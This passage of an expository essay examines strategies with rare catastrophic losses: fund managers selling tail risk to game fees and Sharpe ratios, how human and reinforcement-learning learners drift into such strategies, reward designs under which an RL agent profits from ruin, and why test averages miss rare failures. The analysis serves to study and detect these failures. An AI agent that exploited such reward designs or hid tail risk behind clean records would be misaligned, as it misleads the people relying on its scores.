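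He must also care only about his average income, because a manager who worries about going bankrupt might refuse a plan that fails 61% of the time within ten years. Foster and Young reply that he could run several funds under apparently separate management. With ten independent funds, the chance that at least one survives the decade is more than 99%. Each fund has to take its risk on only one day a year, so he could choose a different day for each.

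Above all, the scheme depends on investors not seeing the mimic's positions. Foster and Young admit that an auditor who found the puts might recognize the scheme, although the mimic could disguise them. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* therefore argues that no pay reform will work unless positions are transparent. In a model where managers must put effort into research, *Portfolio Performance and Agency* reaches the related conclusion that investors need to restrict what a manager may trade, because otherwise he can undo the incentives in his contract.

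The theorem also applies to honest managers. A manager who sells options because he believes he can outsmart the market produces the same record as one who wants to cheat his investors, and the investors face the same losses. A personal stake is even less likely to deter the honest manager, since he expects to gain from it. LJM's founder said he had a large one. Makarov and Plantin cite UBS, which told its shareholders in 2008 that its pay system had not effectively separated alpha from returns due to cheap funding.

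### A contract that removes the reason to gamble

Makarov and Plantin look for a way to stop managers, skilled or not, from gambling. In their model, a manager and her investors both learn how good she is from her returns, and investors give more money to managers with better reputations. She can secretly add any fairly priced gamble to her trades.

A manager benefits from gambling if a better reputation would raise her future income by more than an equal loss of reputation would lower it. This is most likely if investors react strongly to returns and her methods still work in a much larger fund. Impatient managers also find gambling more attractive, because gambling can mislead investors only for a time. In the model, "fallen stars", managers who showed early promise and then disappointed, are especially likely to gamble.

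When a hedge fund does well, it attracts new money, which earns the manager more fees. Lim, Sensoy and Weisbach (2016), in *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers*, find that for the average fund these extra fees are worth at least 1.4 times as much to the manager as the performance fee and her own stake combined.

In a simplified version of their model, Makarov and Plantin let the manager choose a gamble of any shape. She chooses to sell insurance against disasters and adds random noise to the premium so that investors can't recognize the trade. The noise also creates losing months, whose absence could have warned investors. A mimic could copy the visible swings of Strategy S, which gains an average of 0.5 units a month on capital of 120 units. His gamble is fair if he takes a 0.41% chance of ruin each month (0.5/120.5). He would then have a 78% chance of completing five years with a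 record that looks exactly like that of S, including the losing months.

Makarov and Plantin find that a performance fee with a high-water mark gives a manager no reason to gamble if investors neither add nor withdraw money in response to results. When investors do respond to results, the high-water mark generally fails to prevent gambling. The contract they propose defers the manager's pay to dates that depend on her cumulative results. It also raises the promised amount when necessary, so that she never has a better offer elsewhere and doesn't try to renegotiate.

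The contract works because investors eventually learn how skilled she is, whatever gambles she takes. For losses as rare as H's, learning this could take longer than a career. The contract's success doesn't contradict Foster and Young's result, which concerns a mimic who knows from the start that he has no skill and wants to be hired anyway.

### Keeping the job

A manager may prefer a strategy with rare, large losses even when investors can see what he did. In *Reputation Concerns and Slow-Moving Capital* (Malliaris and Yan, 2015), investors work out afterwards which strategy a manager used, update their opinion of his ability, and replace him if his reputation falls below a newcomer's. A manager with an average reputation loses his job after any failure, large or small, so he prefers the strategy that fails least often.

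Let p1 and p2 be a good manager's chances of success with two strategies, where p1 is larger, and let m be the higher of their expected returns. He will choose the one that fails less often even if its expected return is lower, by up to

R = (p1 − p2)(1 + m).

With success rates of 95% and 60% and m equal to 5%, R is 0.35 × 1.05, or 37 percentage points. R is this large because the manager's fee is a share of the whole fund, and one failure costs him the entire fee for the second and last period. A manager who could lose some clients and keep others would sacrifice much less.

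The preference reverses at other levels of reputation. A manager whose reputation is well above average can survive a small loss but not a crash, so he avoids strategies like H. A manager far below average needs a spectacular success to keep his job, and a small steady gain won't help him.

Malliaris and Yan also calculate how many successes in a row restore a manager's reputation after one failure. If good managers succeed 70% of the time and bad ones 60%, it takes two. If the rates are 95% and 90%, it takes thirteen. Investors are right to be unforgiving in the second case, because bad managers fail twice as often as good ones but succeed almost as often, so a success is only weak evidence of ability.

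As evidence, they examine ten indices of hedge fund returns, one for each style of investing, from January 1994 to April 2008. Four had significantly negative skewness, and the funds in those four held more than 40% of the total assets. Only one had significantly positive skewness, and its funds held 0.6% of the assets. The pattern fits their model, but managers would also choose strategies with negative skewness if selling insurance simply paid well.

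### Maximizing the Sharpe ratio

Investors who judge managers by a formula give them the same incentive as a performance fee does. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) look for the strategy that gives a manager with no forecasting ability the highest possible Sharpe ratio. That strategy sells calls, which gives away the largest gains, and sells puts, which adds to the largest losses.

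Giving away gains can improve the Sharpe ratio because an unusually good year raises the standard deviation, which the ratio uses as its measure of risk. Goetzmann and colleagues imagine an analyst who always knows which half of the firms in an industry will do better over the next year. She buys those and bets against the rest. On data from 1981 to 1999, her typical average return is 64% a year and she never has a losing year. Even if she spreads her money across all the industries, her Sharpe ratio is only 4.26, because some years are so much better than others.

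In the main example, the index has an expected return of 15%, a volatility of 15% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.631, and the safe rate is 5%. For each unit of the index, the manager sells 2.58 one-year puts with a strike 12% below the market and 0.77 calls with a strike 12% above it. Selling these options raises the Sharpe ratio to 0.743, close to the 0.748 of the best possible combination of options. The manager loses about 75% if the index ends the year 30% lower, and everything if it ends 37% lower.

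These ratios use the true probabilities, so they already account for the crash. The improvement in an actual record can be much larger. In this example the puts pay out in only about one year in 26, so two-thirds of ten-year records would contain no payout. Santa-Clara and Saretto found an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69 for selling short-dated strangles, which also involves selling both out-of-the-money puts and calls.

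Goetzmann and colleagues discuss a real fund with a similar position. Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund, claimed in 1998 to have the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. It appears to have achieved this partly by selling out-of-the-money puts on share indices. Its manager said the fund could guarantee 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets and would lose money only if the underlying shares fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago, which had invested in the fund, lost nearly $43 million.

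A manager can also improve his Sharpe ratio by changing the size of his bets partway through the measurement period, taking the most risk after the worst results, as the doubling gambler does. Suppose his returns have had a standard deviation of 15% so far and the best Sharpe ratio he can achieve from now on is 0.6. By their formula, if his excess return has averaged 14% a year, he should aim for about 8% for the rest of the period. If it has averaged 2%, he should aim for 30%, and if it has been negative, he should borrow as much as he can.

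### A measure that resists manipulation

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, designed a replacement. For T periods, each lasting Δt years, it is

Θ = 1/[(1 − ρ)Δt] × ln{(1/T) × Σ [(1 + r_t)/(1 + f_t)]^(1 − ρ)}.

Here r_t is the fund's return in period t, f_t is the risk-free return and ρ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The score is the guaranteed yearly return above the risk-free rate that this investor would value as highly as the fund's actual record. With ρ at 3, each term in the sum is one divided by the square of that period's growth factor. A loss of half the fund therefore adds 4 to the sum and a loss of 90% adds 100, and a higher sum means a lower score.

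In an example with a safe rate of zero, one 60-month record has 59 gains of 1% and one loss of 30%, and another has 30 gains of 4.45% and 30 losses of 3.49%. Both have an average monthly return of 0.48% and a standard deviation of 3.97%, so their Sharpe ratios are equal. With ρ at 3, Θ is 1.2% a year for the record with the large loss and 3.0% for the other. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* confirms that the measure penalizes tail risk.

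The formula also removes the reward for changing bet sizes partway through. Each period adds its own term to the sum, so earlier results don't affect which position is best for the next period.

But the measure uses only returns that have already occurred. Without its one bad month, the first record would score 11.9%. H gains 1 unit a month on 120, so a record of H with no month of ruin scores 10.0% a year at any value of ρ, while S would typically score about 4.5%. A single month of ruin would reduce H's score to minus infinity if ρ is above 1. Until that month occurs, the measure ranks H first, as the average return and the Sharpe ratio do.

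The measure is manipulation-proof only on average across all possible outcomes. Foster and Young's mimic can't improve his expected score, because the possibility of ruin makes it minus infinity. But in the years before ruin, his actual score is 9.5%, the same as that of the skilled manager he copies. Paying managers by this score would not keep him out, because investors can't make him pay an unlimited penalty when the fund fails.

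## How learning from experience leads to such strategies

A learner can adopt a strategy like H without the fee motive that a manager may have. Anyone who tries several actions and repeats those with the best results so far will tend to keep a strategy whose rare loss has not happened yet. Psychologists have observed this in people, and the same reasoning applies to machines that learn by trial and error.

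### People who sample the outcomes

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of options. Half read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw only two buttons on a screen, one for each option. Each press drew a random payoff from that option, and these students could press as often as they liked before choosing one option to play for real money.

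| Option A (higher average) | Option B | Chose A after reading | Chose A after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

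The choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32 is the closest to H. The gamble has a slightly larger average loss, but 72% of the students who sampled took it, compared with 36% of those who read the odds. In all six problems, the students who sampled chose as if rare outcomes mattered less. The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in every problem except the one with chances of 20% and 25%.

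Most students stopped sampling early. They made a median of 15 draws per problem, about seven from each button, and an outcome with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven draws. In the problem with the loss of 32, the students who saw the loss less often than its probability implied numbered 12 out of 25. All 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

Recent draws also seemed to count for more. Average payoffs in the later half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half. A rare loss is unlikely to be among the latest draws, so it can count for too little even after many draws.

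Hertwig and colleagues called for separate theories of choices from description and choices from experience. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, thought this was premature. Prospect theory, the standard account, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. When Fox and Hadar applied it to the frequencies each student had seen, it predicted most of the choices, about as well as it did for students who had read the odds.

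Fox and Hadar then asked 46 new students to estimate the probabilities after sampling. The estimates closely followed the frequencies the students had observed, with a median correlation of 0.97. Prospect theory fitted 40% of choices when Fox and Hadar used the true probabilities, and 63% when they used the students' own estimates. On this view, the samples were misleading, but the students judged and used them much as they would have used written odds.

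A later review of 80 data sets by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, supports most of this argument. When one option was certain, reading about the options and sampling them led to choices about 20 percentage points apart. The gap almost disappeared when both options were gambles, at least on the measure used in the 2004 experiment. In 36% of cases where people decided how long to sample, they never saw one of the possible payoffs.

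Small samples were the largest cause of the gap but probably not the only one. Wulff and colleagues still found a gap in 3,681 cases where the observed frequencies were within a tenth of the true probabilities. Ten of 21 studies found that recent draws counted for more than earlier ones, nine found no effect and two found the opposite.

People who had not seen every possible payoff chose the option with the higher observed average 89% of the time, compared with 66% for people who had seen them all.

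### The hot stove effect

An early loss can instead turn a learner away from such a strategy. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. Because learners avoid options that seem bad, they rarely find out when they have underrated one, whereas they discover overrated options by returning to them. Denrell and March conclude that such learning is biased against risky and new options, and that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias.

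Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias remains even if the learner keeps sampling a disappointing option, but less. In his example, payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two draws, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. An initial average of +1 shrinks to an expected 2/12, or 0.17, because the ten new draws dilute it. An initial average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3, or −0.67. The expected final average is −0.14, and 59% of learners end below zero.

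With a rare loss like H's, small samples and the hot stove effect have opposite effects. Suppose many learners try H, replace the capital after any loss, and stop once their average result falls below zero. A loss in month n brings the average to (n − 121)/n, which is negative for the first 120 months. After ten years, 70% of the learners have rightly stopped, but 30% have seen no loss and are still using a strategy that loses money on average. If the monthly risk is 0.5% instead, H makes money on average, but 45% of learners will stop within ten years and never discover their mistake.

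Both effects drive the learner away from a strategy with rare large gains. Whelan's investor at 20 to 1 has a favourable game but loses 95% of rounds. A learner who gives up if they lose the first ten rounds has a 61% chance of giving up at that point.

The two effects may conflict in the choice between an 80% chance of 4 and a certain 3. After free sampling, 88% of students took the gamble. The corresponding figure was 63% in an earlier experiment by Greg Barron and Ido Erev, described by Hertwig and colleagues, where every press counted for real money. A zero then meant missing out on money, which could drive people back to the certain 3. That may explain part of the difference, though the experiments differed in other ways too.

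The hot stove effect also requires a learner who survives the loss. If ruin is final, everyone still playing H has a clean record.

### Value estimates without the loss

In reinforcement learning, a machine acquires a policy by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards. Many methods store a value estimate V for each action and usually choose the action with the highest one. In the simplest case, V estimates the average reward, and after each new reward x the machine changes it by the rule

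V_new = V_old + b(x − V_old).

If b is 1/n after the nth reward, V is the plain average. H's first gain sets it to 1, and each later gain leaves it there. With b fixed at 0.1 and a starting value of 0, V rises after every gain:

| Months without a loss | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The true value is −0.21 throughout, but the rule uses only rewards that have occurred, so the possible loss of 120 has no effect on V.

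When the loss comes, V drops from 1 to −11.1, and the machine stops choosing H. Most learning methods still try apparently bad actions now and then, in case the estimate is wrong. Each trial of H will probably bring another gain, and 24 gains in a row lift V above zero again. The chance of such a run is 79%, so the machine will probably return to H despite the loss. A plain average would keep giving the loss the same weight as every other outcome.

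A machine can practise in a simulator for much longer than a person can trade. In 10,000 simulated months, H's loss occurs about 100 times, and the average is usually negative, as it should be. But if the loss had a one in 100,000 chance of occurring each month, it would have a 90% chance of never occurring in those 10,000 months.

In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (2008), Frank, Mannor and Precup addressed this problem for important events that happen regardless of what the machine does. Learning is slow if such events occur only at their natural rate, so they assumed a simulator in which the designer can make the events more frequent. They corrected for the change by weighting the results, a technique called importance sampling, and proved that their methods for estimating the value of a given policy converge.

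For H, a designer could raise the chance of the loss from 1% to 50%. Each loss then gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each gain a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. The weighted results are −2.4 and +1.98, which still average −0.21. Their standard deviation falls from 12.04 to 2.19, so the machine needs about a thirtieth as many months for the same accuracy. To do this, the designer must already know which event to make more frequent and how likely it really is.

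### Rewards that make ruin attractive

Even if the machine experiences the loss often, the reward may not charge it in full. H's expected score is negative if the reward includes the full loss of 120, but positive under each of the other four designs below:

| Reward design | H's expected score per month played |
|---|---|
| Full loss of 120 | −0.21 |
| Loss limited to the 20 units in the agent's own account | +0.79 |
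| Every reward limited to between −1 and +1 | +0.98 |
| Ruin ends the episode at no cost | +0.99 |
| Loss arrives 24 months later, with a discount factor of 0.99 a month | +0.05 |

Limiting the loss to the account's value is realistic if a lender bears the rest. The limit raises the break-even loss probability from 0.83% to 1/21, or 4.8%. It also rewards larger positions, because at ten times the size the agent gains 10 units in a good month and still loses only 20 in a bad one, for an expected score of +9.7.

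If ruin ends the episode without a penalty, the agent loses only the rewards it would have earned afterwards. Over 60 months, H's expected score is then 44.8, compared with 30 for S, and H stays ahead for any episode of up to 157 months. When future rewards are negative on average, ruin helps the agent's score because it ends the losses. An agent that expects to lose 0.5 units a month for 60 months would improve its score by 30 if it went bankrupt immediately without a penalty.

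Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where γ is usually slightly below 1. It cannot make H attractive if the gain and the loss fall in the same month. But suppose the agent gains 1 unit now and has a 1% chance of losing 121 units d steps later. The value is 1 − 1.21γ^d. At γ = 0.99, this is positive once d reaches 19, which is less than a month if each step is a trading day. If the episode ends before the loss is due, the agent's total reward does not include it at all.

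### Doubling as a learned policy

A reward for reaching a target can lead directly to the doubling system. Suppose an agent starts with 1,023 units at European roulette and scores 1 if it finishes with 1,024, and 0 otherwise. Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play for such a goal. The agent needs 1 unit, so under bold play it stakes 1. After a loss it needs 2 and stakes 2, then 4, and so on up to 512. This reaches the target 99.87% of the time, and no policy can do better, so successful training would produce doubling or another policy with the same success rate. Doubling would still lose 0.31 units on average.

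There is little direct evidence that trained agents learn to double their bets or sell tail risk. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, treat learned doubling as a practical danger in deep hedging, where a neural network learns how much of an asset to hold each day to offset the risk of an option the trader has sold. They limit the network's leverage because it might otherwise take ever larger positions after losses to recover earlier hedging errors. They report no results without the limit, so the paper doesn't show how often this would happen.

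### Training with a fitted tail

Pérez Mendoza and Godin train their networks to minimize conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), here the average of the worst 0.1% of losses. Using this kind of objective can rule out H if the sample includes its loss. For example, the average result in the worst 5% of months is −23.2 for H and −3.6 for S. In a sample without H's loss, the same average for H is +1.

The usual method, empirical CVaR, averages the worst losses in the sample. With 50,000 simulated price paths, the worst 0.1% contains only 50 losses, so a few unusual paths can change the direction of training. Pérez Mendoza and Godin instead fit a curve from extreme value theory to all losses above a lower threshold and use it to estimate the average of the worst 0.1%. A threshold at the 95th percentile would give them 2,500 losses for fitting the curve.

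At each training step, the program simulates paths under the current policy, uses statistical tests to select a threshold, fits the tail and calculates CVaR from the fit. It then adjusts the network to reduce this estimate, holding the threshold fixed. If no threshold passes the tests, it uses empirical CVaR for that step. An earlier version of the method had to recalculate the estimate separately for each policy parameter, which would be very slow for this network's roughly 9,900 parameters.

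In a first test, the losses followed the fitted distribution exactly, and the best policy was known to be (2, −1). The new method started at (4, −3) and reached about (1.99, −0.99) after 100 steps. Using empirical CVaR instead produced a similar path, so fitting the tail made little difference in this test.

In the hedging task, the trader has sold a 63-trading-day call with a strike of 140 on a stock priced at 100. The stock usually moves gradually, but about once in ten years it jumps, typically by almost 50%. The network receives the price, the time left and its previous position. Over four training runs, the fitted-tail method reduced CVaR faster during roughly the first 15 passes through the data. After about 20 passes, the two methods were close.

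Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested the policies on 100,000 new paths, and on 3,000 extreme paths where the option's payoff was in its top 0.1%. Positive numbers are losses:

| Hedging loss | Empirical CVaR | Fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| All paths: mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| All paths: 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| All paths: largest | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| Extreme paths: mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths: 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
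| Extreme paths: largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The policies barely differ on ordinary paths, but the fitted tail reduces the average loss on extreme paths by 43%. Only one path in a thousand is extreme, so this improvement changes the overall mean by less than 0.01.

The figures for the empirical-CVaR policy do not fit together well. About 100 of the 100,000 ordinary paths should also be extreme, and about five of those should produce losses above 49.22. The largest reported loss is 50.09, and a maximum that low would occur in roughly one such test in a hundred. Pérez Mendoza and Godin also varied the training sample from 50,000 to 400,000 paths. The advantage on extreme paths persisted, and neither policy clearly improved. If a shortage of extreme losses were the whole explanation, the advantage should have shrunk as the sample grew.

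Both policies gain 1.31 on average, although the option is worth only about 0.5 under the model's assumptions. Part of the gain must therefore come from trading the stock, which tends to rise in this simulated market. The stock position could be speculative, but a trader who has sold a call also needs to hold stock as protection against a jump. The reported results do not separate speculation from protection.

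The fitted tail can help here because the simulator produces jumps and losses of different sizes. A sample of H that misses the rare loss contains only identical gains, so it has no tail to fit.

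## Judging a learned policy by its average score

Developers usually run a trained policy for some test episodes and report its average score before anyone uses it. The policy is nearly always used for far more episodes than it was tested on. A policy that fails disastrously once in 10,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test episodes without a failure (0.9999^1000). Over a million episodes of use, it would fail about 100 times.

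The tester doesn't know the failure rate. If she starts by treating every rate as equally likely, then after n clean test episodes the chance that the next m uses are also clean is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 1,000 clean episodes, she has an even chance of seeing another 1,000 clean ones, but only a 0.1% chance of a million.

### How many episodes a certificate takes

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for a buyer who receives a policy as a sealed program and can only feed it observations and watch its actions. An episode counts as a failure if the policy doesn't complete the task or if it exceeds a limit on accumulated safety violations. To certify a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, the buyer needs 45 episodes without a failure, because 0.95^45 is just under 0.10. She needs 77 episodes in total if one fails, and 306 if ten fail.

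She has to choose the test size in advance. If she runs 45 episodes and extends the test to 77 whenever she sees one failure, a policy that fails 5% of the time has a 14.5% chance of passing at one stage or the other, instead of the intended 10%. The short test also often rejects good policies. One that fails 1% of the time has only a 64% chance of completing 45 episodes without a failure.

A policy with a 5% failure rate would fail about 50,000 times in a million uses. Showing with 90% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 23,000 episodes without a failure, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

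GS and colleagues tested 12 policies, one for each combination of four training methods and three simulated robot tasks, for 10,000 episodes each. Only two earned the safety certificate. A third narrowly missed it, with failures in 4.6% of episodes and an upper bound of 5.1% on its failure rate. In one task, a four-legged robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. A policy trained with TRPO, a standard method, completed the task in 98.5% of episodes but broke the speed limit in 99.8%. Someone who recorded only task completion would have missed these violations however many episodes they ran.

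In another task, a small robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. With slight noise in its motors, the results were:

| Training method | Mean episode score | Episodes that failed the task or broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 27.0 | 12.1% |
| PPO | 26.5 | 10.9% |
| TRPO with a safety penalty | 21.7 | 3.1% |
| PPO with a safety penalty | 11.1 | 8.1% |

The two policies with the highest mean scores fail most often. The third has the lowest failure rate and is the only one of the four that passes.

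GS and colleagues also calculate a guaranteed minimum for the mean. If every episode score lies between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality implies that with confidence 1 − δ the true mean is at least

observed mean − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)),

where N is the number of episodes. For the third policy in the table this gives −278, although the observed mean is 21.7. The margin of 300 implies that they allowed for scores spread over a range of 20,000. Reducing it to 10 would take about nine million episodes. They describe the bound as the minimum reward the agent would receive, but it limits only the average, and a single episode could score far lower.

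The certificates also depend on the test conditions, and just as much on the safety limit. When GS and colleagues added noise to the third policy's sensors, with a strength of 5% of each reading's range, its failure rate rose from 3% to 39%. The training penalty was meant to hold the average safety cost to 25, but the test allowed 100 per episode. For the running robot trained with TRPO and a penalty, lowering the limit from 100 to 25 raises the average upper bound on the failure rate under small disturbances from 3% to 80%.

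### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Engineers who write software for aircraft faced this problem decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered systems that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit takes three billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines running in parallel.

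One proposed way to avoid very long tests is to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. A tester can measure a failure rate of one in 30,000 hours, and if two versions each failed at that rate independently, they would fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. Butler and Finelli objected that programmers may make the same mistakes, and that checking whether the versions fail independently takes as much testing as checking the whole system directly.

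Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that a program that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running that long again without failing, as in the formula above when m equals n. Evidence such as a mathematical proof or a good development process can strengthen the case, but they doubted it could justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

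The argument applies to extreme requirements. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's failure rate is at most one in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, which is practical in a simulator if the simulator resembles the real conditions.

### What the common summaries leave out

Suppose two delivery robots score 100 for a completed trip, 0 for an abandoned one and −100,000 for injuring someone. Robot A injures a pedestrian on one trip in 10,000 and completes the rest. Robot B never injures anyone but abandons 3% of its trips.

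| Summary | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| True mean score | 90 | 97 |
| Mean score in 1,000 test trips, most likely result | 100 | about 97 |
| Success rate | 99.99% | 97% |
| Best of five attempts, nearly always | 100 | 100 |
| Interquartile mean | 100 | 100 |

B has the higher true mean, but A will score higher in about nine out of ten tests of 1,000 trips, because A will probably cause no injury in that many trips. If the tester knows that an injury lowers a trip's score by 100,000, she can use the rule of three to see that 1,000 trips without an injury are consistent with an injury rate as high as 0.3%, and so with a true mean as low as about −200.

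A learned policy's success rate is equivalent to a strategy's win rate, and neither measures how bad the failures are. Success rate suits tasks where failures are about equally bad, such as picking up objects from a bin. In parcel delivery, however, injuring a pedestrian and abandoning a parcel each count as one failure.

Scoring a policy by the best of several attempts makes sense when someone can check each answer and discard the bad ones. A programmer who runs five candidate programs against a set of tests needs only one to pass. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that serves customers can't discard its failures, so *τ-bench* (2024), a test of such agents, also reports how often all k attempts at a task succeed. Robot B has a nearly 100% chance of succeeding on at least one of five trips and an 86% chance of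 succeeding on all five. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) similarly distinguishes a robot's demonstrated capability from its reliability in use.

The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) for comparing training methods on a set of tasks when researchers have only a few training runs per task. In that setting, a plain mean can depend on one or two tasks with very high scores, and a median uses so little of the data that it varies widely between experiments.

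Discarding the extremes is sensible for that purpose, but a method that produced a ruinous policy in a fifth of its training runs could have the same interquartile mean as one that never did. Agarwal and colleagues also recommended plotting the share of runs that score above each possible level, which would reveal the bad fifth. Even that plot can miss a rare disaster within a run, because it uses one score per run, usually an average over many episodes.

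### Choosing among trained policies

Developers often have dozens of candidate policies and can try only a few with real users. They can first estimate each candidate's mean score from records of the policy already in use, a technique called off-policy evaluation. They then test the few candidates with the highest estimates on real users and keep the best.

Haruka Kiyohara and colleagues, in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024), noted that the usual ways of grading such estimators ignore how much harm the trial itself can do. They borrowed the Sharpe ratio from finance and defined

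SharpeRatio@k = (best true mean among the k − true mean of the existing policy) / (standard deviation of the k true means).

Suppose the existing policy has a mean of 0. One estimator selects three policies with true means of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and another selects three with true means of 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Both find the same best policy, but the first estimator scores 6.1 and the second 0.6, because testing the second estimator's policies harms users much more.

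A very good policy raises the standard deviation along with the best mean, so the ratio may not reflect how good that policy is. For example, if k is 2 and the weaker policy is exactly as good as the existing one, the ratio is always 2, however good the stronger policy is.

The standard deviation also measures only differences between policies, not the variation between one policy's episodes. Strategy S has a mean of 0.5, and the version of Strategy H with a 0.5% monthly chance of ruin has a mean of 0.395. An estimator that selected these two would score 9.5, although Strategy H can lose everything. Grading an estimator also requires the true means, which researchers can get from a long simulation, but developers have only their records. If a disaster follows from actions that the existing policy never takes, those records can't contain it, and developers again face the problem of choosing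 the luckiest clean record.

### Driverless cars

Driving provides the largest public record of a learned system in use. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show a lower rate with 95% confidence. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

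Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports that the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the first of RAND's two distances. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. Its published differences and percentages imply these counts:

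| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in a secondary crash | 30 | 19 | not significant |
| Airbag deployed in a head-on crash | 13 | 9 | not significant |

The record is long enough to answer the question for injuries. Three serious crashes are enough for a usable estimate because human drivers would have had many more. If the figure for human drivers is right, the 95% confidence interval puts the reduction in serious crashes at 85% or more. The estimate for injuries of all kinds also stabilised early. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the comparison at 7.1 million miles had already found 80% fewer injury crashes.

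Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. At RAND's national death rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, with a 21% chance of one or none. *Data*, an article on the Arizona news site tucson.com, found one death in the federal crash reports on Waymo from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them and drove off. With one death in the record, the miles RAND requires rise from 275 million to 435 million. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the latest quarter, and at that pace it would need another 43 years to reach 8.8 billion.

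Most of the evidence on injuries comes from Waymo, but independent researchers have found a similar pattern. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that drivers would typically report to the police. The comparison used 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles and 222 billion miles by human drivers, according to Carrier Management (2026). There were 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

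Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to comparing Waymo with the average human driver, who may have an old car without automatic braking. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles partly addresses this objection by comparing Waymo with the newest human-driven cars. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

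An average over several cities can hide a poor result in one of them. The IIHS reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the Austin sample was small. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that combined safety figures can make unusual cases seem less important.

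Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways. The tucson.com article reports that in May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars behave around construction sites, although federal data showed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction. Waymo acted on a known weakness before it appeared in the local crash record, so comparing crash rates could not have revealed the need for the pause.

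The total also combines many versions of the software, and each new version starts with no miles of its own. If a new version were as dangerous as a human driver, we would expect about 11 serious crashes in its first 50 million miles, enough to notice, but only about half a death. Some 4,000 Waymo cars also run similar software, so a single fault could cause many crashes at once. The usual confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent.

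### Language models and agents

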